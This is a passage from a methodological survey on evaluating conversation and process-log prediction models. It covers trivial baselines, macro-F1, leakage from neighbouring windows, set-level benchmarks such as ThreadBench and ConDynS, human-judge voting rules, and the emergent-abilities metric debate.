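When a few activities dominate a log, a model can be accurate without ever predicting the others. Weytjens and Weber therefore also report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each activity. Suppose a test contains 90 checks, 5 queries and 5 cancellations. One model always predicts a check. Another correctly predicts 80 checks, 4 queries and 4 cancellations, but mistakes 5 checks for queries, 5 checks for cancellations, and the remaining query and cancellation for checks. The first model has slightly higher accuracy (90% against 88%), but the second has a much higher macro-F1 (0.69 against 0.32).

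| Model | Accuracy | F1, checks | F1, queries | F1, cancellations | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts a check | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Predicts all three | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

A company that wants warning of cancellations should choose the model that predicts all three, despite its lower accuracy. On the purchase orders, Weytjens and Weber found high accuracy but very low macro-F1, because the models had learned the common activities but not the rare ones. On the loan applications, the networks beat the rule by more in macro-F1 than in accuracy, so much of their advantage probably came from predicting less common activities. Among the networks, language models were generally more accurate than LSTMs, but LSTMs generally had higher macro-F1.

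Macro-F1 can depend too heavily on a few cases. If a log has 40 activities and one occurs only once in a test of 1,000 steps, predicting that step correctly adds 0.001 to accuracy but can add 0.025 to macro-F1.

### Repeating the previous dialogue act

For conversations, an even simpler rule is to predict that the next dialogue act will be the same as the previous one. This rule is right only when the act repeats, so its accuracy equals the share of acts that match the one before. *The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) calculated this share for three collections. It was 13.5% for SGD, a set of simulated service dialogues that crowd workers rewrote in natural language; 9.9% for STAR, in which people played the part of the service system; and 23.2% for AMI, a set of recorded meetings.

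They also tested two 7-billion-parameter language models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, on SGD and AMI. The models got the text of the five preceding utterances and, in most conditions, four worked examples, each with its own five utterances and the correct next act. The table gives accuracy in the first of two samples, weighted to match the real share of continuations. The second sample gave similar results.

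| Condition | SGD, Qwen | SGD, Mistral | AMI, Qwen | AMI, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.261 | 0.234 | 0.123 | 0.233 |
| Random examples | 0.346 | 0.294 | 0.103 | 0.122 |
| Similar examples, test conversation excluded | 0.516 | 0.474 | 0.114 | 0.136 |
| Similar examples, test conversation allowed | 0.489 | 0.447 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Repeating the previous act | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.232 | 0.232 |

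Both models easily beat repetition on the service dialogues. On the meetings, Mistral without examples only matched it, and every other result was worse.

Whether this comparison is fair depends on what information a forecaster would have in practice. A service system can identify the act it has just performed, so it could use the rule of repeating that act. To use the rule in a meeting, someone would have to label each remark as people spoke. The models had the text of the previous remark but not its label, whereas the rule used the label. Amini and colleagues treat repetition as a reference point rather than a competitor if the aim is to test predictions for new conversations without such labels.

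### Examples from the same conversation

The last two rows for the language models differ only in whether the four examples could come from the conversation being tested. To predict the act of segment 12 in a meeting, a model gets the text of segments 7 to 11. The most similar example in the collection will probably be segments 6 to 10 of the same meeting, which share four of the five segments. That example is labelled with the correct act for segment 11, so the prompt includes the label of the previous act. When Amini and colleagues chose examples by word overlap, the example from one segment earlier was among the four for 97.6% of SGD test cases and 99.3% of AMI test cases.

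If the evaluation is supposed to measure performance on new conversations, this is *leakage*, because information from the test conversation has reached the model in a way that wouldn't happen in use. But leakage of this kind doesn't simply raise the score. A model that copies the neighbour's label gains when the act continues and loses when it changes. With c as the share of continuations, the overall effect is

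c × (change on continuations) + (1 − c) × (change on other cases).

In the meetings, where c is 0.232, a model could gain 30 percentage points in accuracy on continuations and lose 9 points on the other cases with almost no change in overall accuracy. It would still have become much more like the repetition rule.

The measured effects followed this pattern but didn't cancel completely. When the same meeting was available, Qwen wrongly repeated the previous act in 34% of the cases where the act changed, up from 10%. Over both samples, the probability it gave to the correct act rose about thirteenfold on continuations (as a geometric average) and fell by about 40% when the act changed. Its overall accuracy rose by only 3.6 percentage points. On the service dialogues, copying hardly increased, Qwen's accuracy showed no clear change, and Mistral's fell by 3.8 points.

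Leakage can also happen in training, if researchers cut conversations into overlapping windows and then divide the windows at random between training and test data. Amini and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier based on word counts. Compared with keeping each conversation entirely in the training or test data, a random division lowered the classifier's overall score on SGD and STAR but raised it on AMI. Removing each test window's two neighbours from the training data eliminated 84–93% of the gain on continuations, while removing other windows from the same conversation made almost no difference. The neighbours had no detectable effect on a fine-tuned neural network, so the effect of leakage depends on the model as well as the data.

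We don't know how many published results this affects. Of the 78 studies that Amini and colleagues reviewed, four divided the data by window and 22 didn't clearly state how they divided it. One of the four, by Tanaka and others in 2019, used windows of five utterances and gave its model the correct acts of those utterances. The answer to a typical test case therefore appears in the next five windows. If 80% of windows go into training at random, the probability that at least one of those five does is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. Amini and colleagues couldn't measure how this exposure affected the published score because they couldn't obtain the necessary code and data, and they deliberately introduced all the leakage in their own experiments. Their language models were also weak at the task, which may have made them more likely to copy.

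### Credit for plausible acts

In the counselling study, the rule counts transitions in the same way as the rule for business records. Because more than one next act can be reasonable, Rudolph and colleagues added two measures that are more lenient than an exact match. *Top-3 accuracy* gives credit if the recorded act is among the model's three best guesses. *Cum70* gives credit if the model's prediction is among the most common successors of the last act that together account for 70% of transitions from that act in the training conversations.

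Top-3 accuracy allows three guesses, but one of them must match what happened. Under Cum70, a prediction can count as correct without matching what happened. Suppose 50% of questions led to an answer, 25% led to another question and the rest led to various other acts. After a question, a prediction of "answer" or "question" would then count as correct whatever the person did.

| Forecaster | Macro-F1 | Top-3 accuracy | Cum70 |
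|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest successors | 0.056 | 0.315 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.091 | 0.254 | 0.550 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.003 | 0.208 | 0.751 |
| Best fine-tuned model by macro-F1 | 0.102 | 0.342 | 0.894 |

Cum70 measures how conventional predictions are rather than how accurate. The rule always gets a perfect score because its first guess is always the most common successor, while a forecaster who correctly predicted every unusual act would score lower. The simple recurrent network hardly ever predicted the rarer acts correctly, but it beat GPT-5-mini by 20 points on this measure, probably by repeatedly predicting a few common acts.

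GPT-5-mini's low score on Cum70 still shows that its predictions were less typical than real behaviour, since by definition people in the training conversations chose one of the plausible acts at least 70% of the time. The model was at a disadvantage partly because it lacked the rule's transition counts from 80% of the conversations and the human label for the last utterance. Putting the transition table in its prompt would show whether it could use these routines when given them.

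Rudolph and colleagues' own method trains a model to keep its predicted probabilities close to that table. On the counselling data, this raised both macro-F1 and Cum70, so the table contained useful information. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, the strongest version of the method improved the two lenient measures, raising Cum70 from 0.901 to 0.986 and top-3 accuracy from 0.765 to 0.771, but it lowered macro-F1 from 0.169 to 0.144. For 69% of the act labels in Switchboard, the most common next act is a plain statement, so the method pushed the model towards predicting statements and away from rarer acts.

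### Reply links in group discussions

Trivial rules are just as useful when a model labels a finished conversation. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads for Collaborative Learning Analysis* (Ravi, David and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts of small groups, mostly high-school students, working together. For each utterance, a language model had to name the earlier utterance it responded to or mark it as the start of a new thread.

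They looked separately at different kinds of utterance in three transcripts. For utterances that change the topic, OpenAI's o3-mini had an accuracy of 0.43, a macro-F1 of 0.09 and a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.18. The three scores differ so much because each earlier utterance counts as a separate label, and most of these labels are rare. If the human annotators mark 6 of 14 utterances as new threads and link each of the other 8 to a different earlier utterance, a rule that always answers "new thread" has an accuracy of 0.43, a macro-F1 of 0.07 and a kappa of 0.

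Ravi and colleagues didn't test such a rule, but something similar probably explains part of o3-mini's accuracy. Its accuracy and kappa imply a chance agreement of about 0.30 for topic changes, compared with about 0.01 for utterances that continue an earlier idea without an explicit linking word. Chance agreement of 0.30 requires the model and the annotators to have shared at least one frequent answer, and both were instructed to start a new thread when somebody moves to a new topic. The kappa of 0.18 suggests the model did somewhat better than the rule. GPT-4.1 was slightly less accurate (0.40) but had a higher macro-F1 (0.18) and kappa (0.26). With only three transcripts, these differences are very uncertain.

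In a simpler task from the same paper, GPT-4.1 had to decide whether each utterance tried to elicit a response from somebody. This was true of 29% of utterances, so always answering "no" would be right about 71% of the time. Three of the nine prompting methods did worse than this rule, with accuracies of 66–68% and kappas of 0.10 or less. The best method had an accuracy of 85% and a kappa of 0.64, so the model could do better than the rule.

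### What a margin over a trivial rule shows

A model's margin over a trivial rule depends on which rule is used. The counting rule predicts the act that most often followed the last one, so on the data used for counting, no other rule based only on the last act, including repetition, can be right more often. Amini and colleagues report only repetition, so the 23.2% that most of their results on meetings failed to reach was a weak baseline. On the service dialogues, where the act usually changes, Qwen's 38-point lead over repetition might be much smaller against the counting rule.

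A model that beats the counting rule must be using something other than the label of the last event, but that could be just the label before it. Researchers could check by counting which event most often follows each *pair* of events. This is practical for the payment requests in Weytjens and Weber's study, where 18 activities form 324 ordered pairs and there are about 30,000 steps to count. The 60 acts in the counselling study form 3,600 pairs, but there are only 5,457 utterances, so most of the counts would be zero or near zero. Rudolph and colleagues used single acts for this reason.

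A model that fails to beat the rule may have learned nothing useful, or there may be nothing more to learn. Weytjens and Weber think the three travel and payment logs leave little room to improve on the rule, because they have few activities and a few histories account for many of the cases. Training a small network on the same data is a useful test, because if the network beats the rule, there was room for improvement.

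Leakage has to be ruled out separately, because it can raise or lower the margin. Amini and colleagues recommend dividing the data by conversation before cutting it into windows, excluding the test conversation from the examples, and reporting continuations and changes separately. A model without leakage can also score high on continuations and low on changes when people tend to repeat an act, so rerunning the test without examples from the same conversation is more informative than that pattern. On the service dialogues, excluding those examples did not detectably reduce accuracy. This precaution doesn't help if a language model learned the test conversations during pretraining, which is possible with public collections.

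Even a large margin without leakage measures only next-step prediction. The models in these dialogue-act tests received the real conversation up to each prediction, so they never had to continue from their own mistakes, which a model must do when it simulates a whole conversation.

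## Studies that compare whole simulated conversations with real ones

Researchers can test a model that simulates whole conversations by comparing each simulated conversation with the real one it should reproduce, or by comparing a set of simulated conversations with a set of real ones. A model that does well on one comparison can do badly on the other.

### Matching one conversation or a set

Suppose four customers contact a help desk. Each conversation begins with a question (Q) and an answer (A) and ends with a thank-you (T) or a complaint (C). One simulator never produces complaints but gets everything else right. Another produces exactly the four real conversations but assigns each to the wrong customer.

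| | Real | No complaints | Wrong customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Q A T | Q A T | Q A Q A C |
| Ben | Q A Q A T | Q A Q A T | Q A C |
| Carla | Q A C | Q A T | Q A Q A T |
| David | Q A Q A C | Q A Q A T | Q A T |
| Average Levenshtein similarity | | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Conversations ending in a complaint | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The simulator that never produces complaints closely matches the real conversations in one-by-one comparisons, but a company that used it for planning would expect no complaints. The simulator that mixes up the customers gives the right complaint rate but is useless for predicting what Carla will do.

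Comparing sets of conversations reveals differences only in the properties measured. The average length is four turns in all three columns, so both simulators would pass a test of average length. Testing properties one at a time can also miss errors in how they combine. If real complaints came only at the end of long conversations and simulated ones only at the end of short ones, the share of complaints and the share of long conversations could still both match the real data.

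Real data can also show the same split between individual and overall similarity. In *Wiki-Talkie*, Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) had four language models write the next comment in discussions between Wikipedia editors, in five languages. Compared individually, the models' comments were hardly more similar to the editors' actual comments than random pairs of sentences are to each other. Their BERTScores were all about 0.84 to 0.85, but when rescaled so that random pairs score 0, they were close to 0 and never above 0.105. The overall mix of dialogue acts was much closer to the real one, with a divergence mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, where 0 means identical.

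### ConDynS

Two arguments about different subjects can unfold in the same way. Both might begin politely, turn sarcastic and end with a concession. Jung, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics*, introduced a score called ConDynS for this kind of similarity. It takes four steps:

1. A language model summarises how each conversation unfolds, leaving out its topic.
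2. The model turns each summary into an ordered list of patterns, such as "responds with sarcasm".
3. For each pattern in one conversation's list, the model searches the full transcript of the other conversation and gives a score from 0 to 1. A pattern that doesn't occur gets 0, and one that directly follows the previous pattern on the list gets 1. Patterns that occur out of order, or with others in between, get less.
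4. The program averages these scores, repeats the comparison in the other direction and averages the two results.

The list preserves the order of events, while the transcript contains patterns that the summary may have left out. The comparison has to run in both directions because one conversation can contain all of the other's patterns and more. If one conversation has five patterns and another has only the first three, the shorter one scores 1 because all its patterns occur in the longer one. The longer one scores 0.6 because only three of its five occur in the shorter one. ConDynS is the average of the two scores, 0.8.

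To test the score, Jung and colleagues needed conversations whose relative similarity they already knew. They started with 50 real conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change a poster's opinion. Half of them turned into personal attacks, and each of these was paired with one on a similar topic that did not. People had written summaries of how all 50 unfolded, without seeing how they ended. For each real conversation, a language model wrote one conversation from that conversation's summary and another from its counterpart's summary. A good measure should rate the one written from the original's own summary as more similar to the original.

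ConDynS did so in over 90% of cases, whether both new conversations had the original's topic or neither did. In a harder version of the test, only the conversation that unfolded differently kept the original's topic.

| Measure | Same topic | Different topic | Topic misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConDynS | 92% | 94% | 86% |
| ConDynS with two pattern lists, no transcript | 86% | 80% | 84% |
| Language model's rating of two summaries | 80% | 72% | 56% |
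| Embedding similarity of two transcripts | 52% | 50% | 2% |

The embedding score performed at the level of guessing (50%) until the topic became misleading, and then it was wrong in 49 of 50 cases. It evidently measured what people talked about rather than how the conversation went. The advantage of using transcripts within ConDynS is less certain, because one case equals two percentage points and the lead in the last column is a single case.

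The test may favour measures that use summaries, because a model wrote the new conversations from summaries. Jung and colleagues reduced this problem by using human-written summaries to generate the conversations and machine-written ones to compute the score. They also found that the simulated conversations contained less vulgar language than real ones, so accuracy on real conversations could differ.

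Real data also provide some support. Grouping 200 ChangeMyView conversations by ConDynS produced two main groups. In one, 34% of the conversations had changed the poster's mind, compared with 1% in the other. The grouping did not use the recorded outcomes, but it was based on full transcripts, in which a poster may say that they changed their mind.

The test shows that ConDynS can usually identify which of two conversations is more similar to a third, but it does not show what a given score means. Scores between real conversations provide a reference point. Among short ChangeMyView exchanges between two people, pairs with no speaker in common averaged 0.35 and pairs with a shared speaker 0.37. Pairs in which both conversations had changed the poster's mind averaged 0.52. If a simulated exchange scored 0.40 against the real one, its score would be only 8% of the way from the no-shared-speaker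 average of 0.35 to a perfect score of 1.

### ThreadBench

Yu and colleagues compare sets instead. The 9,817 Reddit threads in ThreadBench cover eight subjects, from cameras to health problems, and the benchmark has 12 measures in four groups:

- *Uniformity* covers how much the comments in a thread repeat one another in exact phrases, in expression and in meaning.
- *Expression* covers personal stories and the variety of emotions.
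- *Tone* covers the shares of polite, neutral and impolite comments and of replies that openly disagree.
- *Interaction* covers the depth of replies, the distance between comments in the reply tree and the variation in comment length.

For each measure, the benchmark compares 150 simulated threads with 150 real ones on the same subject, using two statistical tests. The Mann–Whitney test checks whether values in one set tend to be higher than in the other. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so it can also detect a difference in spread. If half of the real threads were 20% polite and half 80%, while all simulated threads were about 50% polite, only the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect the difference. A simulator passes a measure if neither test finds a significant difference at the 5% level.

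Yu and colleagues set the agreement ceiling by comparing two samples of real threads with each other, which passed both tests 94.3% of the time. This mostly confirms that the tests work as designed, since a test at the 5% level should wrongly detect a difference about 5% of the time. At that rate, a perfect simulator would pass 11.3 of the 12 measures on average, and if the measures were independent, it would pass all 12 only about half the time.

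Two existing simulators, OASIS and SynthPAI, passed 0–17% of the measures, depending on the subject and the language model. In OASIS, every comment replied to the original post. In SynthPAI, 85% of comments replied to another comment, compared with 46% in real threads.

The paper's own generator, ThreadPDG, starts from a real thread. A planning model uses the thread to plan what each new comment should do, and a writing model generates the new comments without access to the real ones. ThreadPDG makes up to three drafts and combines branches from them. It passed 58–100% of the measures with two recent models, but only 17–42% with the older GPT-4o-mini. The table shows averages over the eight subjects.

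| Language model | One draft | Up to three drafts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 48% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 28% |

Much of the two recent models' success came from choosing among drafts. For each new thread, the program picks a random real thread as a target and chooses the branches that bring the new thread's measurements closest to the target's. The targets don't come from the real threads in the final test, so the program can't copy the answers. But it selects for the same properties that the benchmark tests, so passing is weaker evidence about unmeasured properties.

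Some results outside the 12 measures are encouraging. About 6% of comments opened with agreement in both the real threads and ThreadPDG's, compared with 35% for OASIS and 30% for SynthPAI. But the planning model had seen the real comments and set a stance for each new one, so this similarity may also come partly from the real thread.

### The borrowed reply tree

ThreadPDG copies the number of comments, the entire reply tree, and a rough length for each comment from the real thread. Two of the 12 measures, reply depth and distance between comments, depend only on the tree. On camera threads, these were the only two measures that ThreadPDG passed with GPT-4o-mini.

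With both left out, ThreadPDG would still pass 50–100% of the remaining ten measures when run with the two recent models, far more than the other simulators. But its passes on the tree measures don't show that a language model can predict who will answer whom. The method in this form also can't forecast the discussion under a new post, because it needs a real thread to copy. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and describe ThreadPDG as a case study rather than a general solution.

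### Passing because the sample is small

A pass means the tests didn't find a difference, and a pass becomes more likely as the sample gets smaller. Suppose a measure follows a bell curve and the simulated threads are off by a fifth of a standard deviation. The table gives the approximate probability that the Mann–Whitney test misses this difference.

| Threads in each set | Difference missed |
|---|---|
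| 30 | 88% |
| 150 | 61% |
| 1,500 | less than 0.1% |

A research group could therefore raise its simulator's pass rate by testing fewer threads. But with enough threads, nearly every simulator would fail, because no simulation is perfect and even unimportant differences would become statistically significant. Yu and colleagues prove that the probability of passing a measure approaches zero as the samples grow, unless the real and simulated distributions are identical. Pass rates can be compared only between simulators tested on the same number of threads.

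The size of the difference between simulated and real threads is more informative than a count of passes, which treats all failures as equal. With GPT-5.4-mini, all three simulators failed the politeness measure on camera threads. The *Wasserstein distance* from the real threads, the average amount by which values would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other, was 6 percentage points for ThreadPDG, 7 for OASIS and 26 for SynthPAI. Two random samples of real camera threads were about 4 points apart.

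### People as judges

Yu and colleagues also had 436 people read pairs of threads about the same post, one real and one simulated. The raters could pick the thread they thought was real or answer that they couldn't tell. By majority vote, they failed to tell ThreadPDG's threads from real ones 78.7% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OASIS's threads and 58.7% for SynthPAI's.

The voting rule makes these percentages hard to interpret. A pair counts as "not distinguished" if the raters who chose the simulated thread and those who couldn't tell together outnumber those who chose the real one. If 15 raters split 6 for the real thread, 5 for the simulated one and 4 undecided, the pair counts as not distinguished, although the real thread got the most votes. The percentage expected by chance also depends on how often raters say they can't tell. If 15 raters chose among the three answers at random,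 about 91% of pairs would count as not distinguished. If they guessed only between the two threads, 50% would.

The rule also counts a pair as not distinguished if every rater picks the simulated thread as the real one, even though they must have noticed some difference. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, make a similar point about a Turing test in which judges mistook a GPT model for the human 70% of the time. The judges could tell the two apart quite well but were wrong about which was human. A model can get this result by always giving the reply that seems most human, even though real people's replies vary.

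ThreadPDG's lead of almost 18 points over OASIS is more informative than any of the percentages alone, because the same rule applied to both. With about 80 pairs per simulator, a lead that large is unlikely to be chance. But people did not distinguish OASIS and SynthPAI threads from real ones in about 60% of pairs, even though both simulators failed nearly every statistical test. People reading one pair at a time may therefore miss differences that are clear across 150 threads.

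### Real context with one simulated act

Kang and colleagues compared the order of dialogue acts, such as informing, requesting or thanking, in simulated and real conversations. They used MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which people look for restaurants, hotels and sights in Cambridge. For each customer turn they tested, a model read the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own version of the turn. A program then labelled the acts in the model's version. On the human turns, the program's labels exactly matched the original annotation 88.6% of the time.

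The researchers then counted how often single acts, pairs and triples occurred, and calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between the real and simulated frequencies. A distance of 0 means the frequencies are identical. In the *tandem* method, a *base* model, which has learned only to continue text, proposes several replies, and a model trained as an assistant picks one.

| Model | One act | Two acts | Three acts |
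|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 0.088 | 0.219 | 0.280 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.175 | 0.272 | 0.325 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, assistant | 0.119 | 0.273 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.180 | 0.282 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 0.184 | 0.354 | 0.389 |

The tandem method came closest to the real frequencies. The evidence that base models are better than assistants is mixed, because the assistant version of Qwen2.5-14B was closer than the base version on single acts and about equal to it on longer sequences.

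In each triple, the first two acts come from the real conversation and only the last comes from the model, so these distances don't measure how well the model can simulate a whole conversation, where errors would build up. If a model produces the right act 80% of the time, 80% of these triples will be entirely right. If it had to produce all three acts, only 51% would be (0.8³), even if one mistake didn't make the next more likely.

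The copied context also explains part of the rise from left to right in the table. Suppose simulated customers say thank you as often as real ones, but at the wrong moments. The distance for single acts would be 0, but the distance for pairs would be higher because it also depends on the preceding act. Adding the same real acts to the simulated and real sequences can reveal such errors but can't cancel any, so the distance can't fall if the sequences end at the same turns. The rise from 0.088 to 0.280 is therefore not evidence that the tandem method loses track of longer conversations.

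Distances also rise with sequence length because most triples are rare, and the counts of rare sequences vary more by chance. To check this, Kang and colleagues repeatedly split the human conversations at random and compared the parts. For sequences of up to three acts, the parts resembled each other more than the models' conversations resembled the human ones, so chance alone doesn't explain the models' distances.

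### Differences in specific behaviours

Comparing sets can also show how simulated people behave differently from real ones. In Fucci and colleagues' study, the models made more requests and promised more changes than the human editors. Requests' share of all acts was up to 18 percentage points too high, and promises' share up to 11 points too high. The models reported fewer completed changes and reacted negatively less often. They had not edited any articles, which probably explains why they promised work instead of reporting it.

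The models came closest to the real mix of acts when they saw 5 to 20 earlier comments by the editor they were imitating. Adding a description of the editor based on their user page made little difference to the mix and generally made individual comments less similar to the real ones. The models wrote only the next comment in a real discussion, so the study can't show whether they would become even more agreeable when talking only to one another.

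*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) tests longer continuations with a framework called CoCoEval, which uses 300 real conversations from meetings and debates. A model reads 30 turns and writes the next 30, playing all the participants. A judging model then counts instances of ten kinds of behaviour that make conversations less orderly, including misunderstandings, interruptions, repetition and evasive answers.

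When simply told to write a humanlike conversation, the models produced far fewer of these behaviours than people did, especially when they wrote all 30 turns at once. When the instruction listed the ten behaviours and told the models to match their frequency in the preceding conversation, the models produced too many. After training on human conversations, GPT-4.1 was instead too repetitive and redundant.

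The judging model also rated the consistency of each conversation from 1 to 10. Human conversations averaged 5.2, compared with 8.2 for conversations that a model wrote one turn at a time and 9.6 for those it wrote five turns at a time. If the aim is realism, ratings further above the human average are worse. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MPCEval*, likewise found that human conversations did not score highest on every measure of quality for group conversations. They recommend reporting separate measures of who speaks, what they say and whether it fits the speaker.

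The counts in CoCoEval are less certain than the ratings might suggest, because people agree only slightly on what counts as an unclear answer, for example. Two human annotators who labelled the same turns had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.17, and the judging model's average kappa with them was 0.25. Random labelling errors could not produce such a large gap between human and simulated conversations, but a systematic error might contribute to it. The human conversations are transcripts of speech, in which people break off sentences and start again, and a judge may mistake some of these breaks for interruptions or unclear intentions.

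## What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose a company reports that its model predicts conversations with 80% accuracy. The figure could be an average over turns or over conversations. The model may have been given the real conversation up to each turn, or had to continue from its own predictions. Either choice can change the result by more than the usual gap between competing models. The margin of error may also be twice as large as it looks.

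### Length

A model that gets each turn right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets every turn of a 10-turn conversation right 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and every turn of a 30-turn conversation right 4% of the time. If a benchmark's new edition has longer conversations, exact match will fall for every model, even if none has become worse at predicting a turn.

Errors in real data tend to cluster, which changes the calculation. If the model gets every turn right in half of the conversations and 80% of turns right in the other half, its average is still 90%, but it gets 55% of 10-turn conversations entirely right. The per-conversation figure can't be calculated from the per-turn figure, so a report needs both.

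### Sudden jumps and smooth progress

The effect of length was central to a debate about how language models improve as they grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from the choice of score. If each token of an answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability p to the power L. The average number of wrong tokens, which is roughly the edit distance, is L(1 − p). For a five-token answer, steady progress on single tokens looks like this:

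| Each token right | Exact match | Wrong tokens on average |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.5% | 3.25 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.50 |
| 65% | 12% | 1.75 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, exact match rose suddenly with model size, but the edit distance of the same outputs improved gradually. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match, so their apparent failure was partly due to the small sample.

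They also re-examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that had been identified by hand. The jumps that Google's LaMDA models had shown under the multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) argues that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 is one edit away but wrong by 7,000. The paper also lists studies that found jumps even with a graded score. Du and others (2024) found them with Brier scores on two exam-style benchmarks, and Gu and others (2025) found them in validation loss when models learned facts from invented biographies. In contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp jump on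 any of 12 benchmarks among more than 5,700 published models. This evidence is weaker than it seems because pooling many model families that each jump at a different size would also give a smooth curve.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits parts of both accounts. They trained hundreds of small networks of each size on an addition task, varying only the random seed. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, those that could add numbers longer than any in training and those that mostly couldn't. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size, but someone training only one network per size could see either a jump or a steady rise. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a graded score, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

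Graded scores don't make every result predictable either. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) traces the difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice results to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% will choose it if the other three options have 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if one of them has 40%.

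Exact match and edit distance can both describe the same outputs correctly. A rise in exact match from 12% to 77% is a real change for someone who needs the whole sum, regardless of how token-level accuracy changed. The gradual edit-distance curve is more useful for predicting how good the next model will be. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a continuous score, a breakdown by task difficulty and different prompts before calling it emergent.

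### Turns or conversations

Suppose a test contains 90 conversations of 4 turns and 10 conversations of 100 turns. Model A gets 90% of turns right in the short conversations and 50% in the long ones. Model B gets 80% and 70%.

| | Short conversations | Long conversations | Average by turn | Average by conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 61% | 86% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 73% | 79% |

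The ten long conversations contain 1,000 of the 1,360 turns, so they account for most of the average by turn but only a tenth of the average by conversation. Model B has the higher average by turn and the lower average by conversation. If a program has to act at every turn, the average by turn estimates how often it will act correctly. A company that cares equally about each customer should average by conversation. A company that expects a larger share of long conversations than the test contains needs the separate figures for long and short conversations, because neither average will apply to it.

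### The real history or the model's own output

Scoring each turn given the real history, as Kümmerer and Bethge propose for eye movements, does not show how mistakes build up when a model continues from its own output. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time after a correct turn, but only 30% of the time after one of its own mistakes. Given the real history, its accuracy is 90% at every turn. When it continues from its own output, its accuracy falls from 90% at the first turn to 84% at the second (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) and 80% at the third, then settles at 75%, for an average of 79% over ten turns.

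Some errors appear only when a model continues a conversation on its own. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) predicts how discussions will end by writing possible continuations, and a common failure is writing a turn for the wrong speaker. A test that supplies the next speaker's name would not detect this error.

It's useful to report accuracy one turn ahead, three turns ahead and so on, with a trivial predictor's score at each distance. At long distances, it often makes more sense to check whether the model predicted an outcome, such as a complaint, than whether it predicted the fifth turn ahead.

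Even a record of what really happened is the wrong test for a model whose output changes what people do. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Visual Gym*, study assistants that watch somebody work and give advice. In a recording, a cook about to serve raw meat will serve it whatever the assistant says, so the researchers built simulated kitchens, apartments and phone menus where users played by language models can respond to advice. The best assistant, Claude Opus 5.5, got the user to complete 53.5% of tasks within the time limit, but the figure may be different with human users.

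### When the forecast comes and whether it changes

When a model forecasts whether an online discussion will turn hostile, a single accuracy figure can hide a lot about timing. The model reads one comment at a time and can raise an alarm after each. By the usual rule, one alarm at any point counts as a prediction that the conversation will end in a personal attack, even if the model later predicts otherwise. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 conversations from ChangeMyView, half of which ended with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness or hostility. The table shows three of the models.

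| Model | Accuracy | False alarms | Average warning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 55.5% | 4.7 comments | +4.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 34.6% | 4.0 comments | +2.9 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 34.2% | 3.9 comments | +1.8 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of calm conversations in which the model raised an alarm. The warning length is the number of comments between the alarm and the attack, averaged over the attacks the model predicted. CRAFT, an older and much smaller network, gives the longest warnings but raises an alarm in more than half the calm conversations. A model that raised an alarm after every opening comment would give the longest possible warnings and still be right half the time.

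Recovery measures whether the model revises its forecast sensibly. It is the percentage of conversations in which the model withdrew a false alarm by the end, minus the percentage in which it withdrew a justified alarm. CRAFT also has the highest recovery, but it has the most false alarms to withdraw. Mistral's advantage over Gemma2 is more informative, because the two are nearly equal on everything else.

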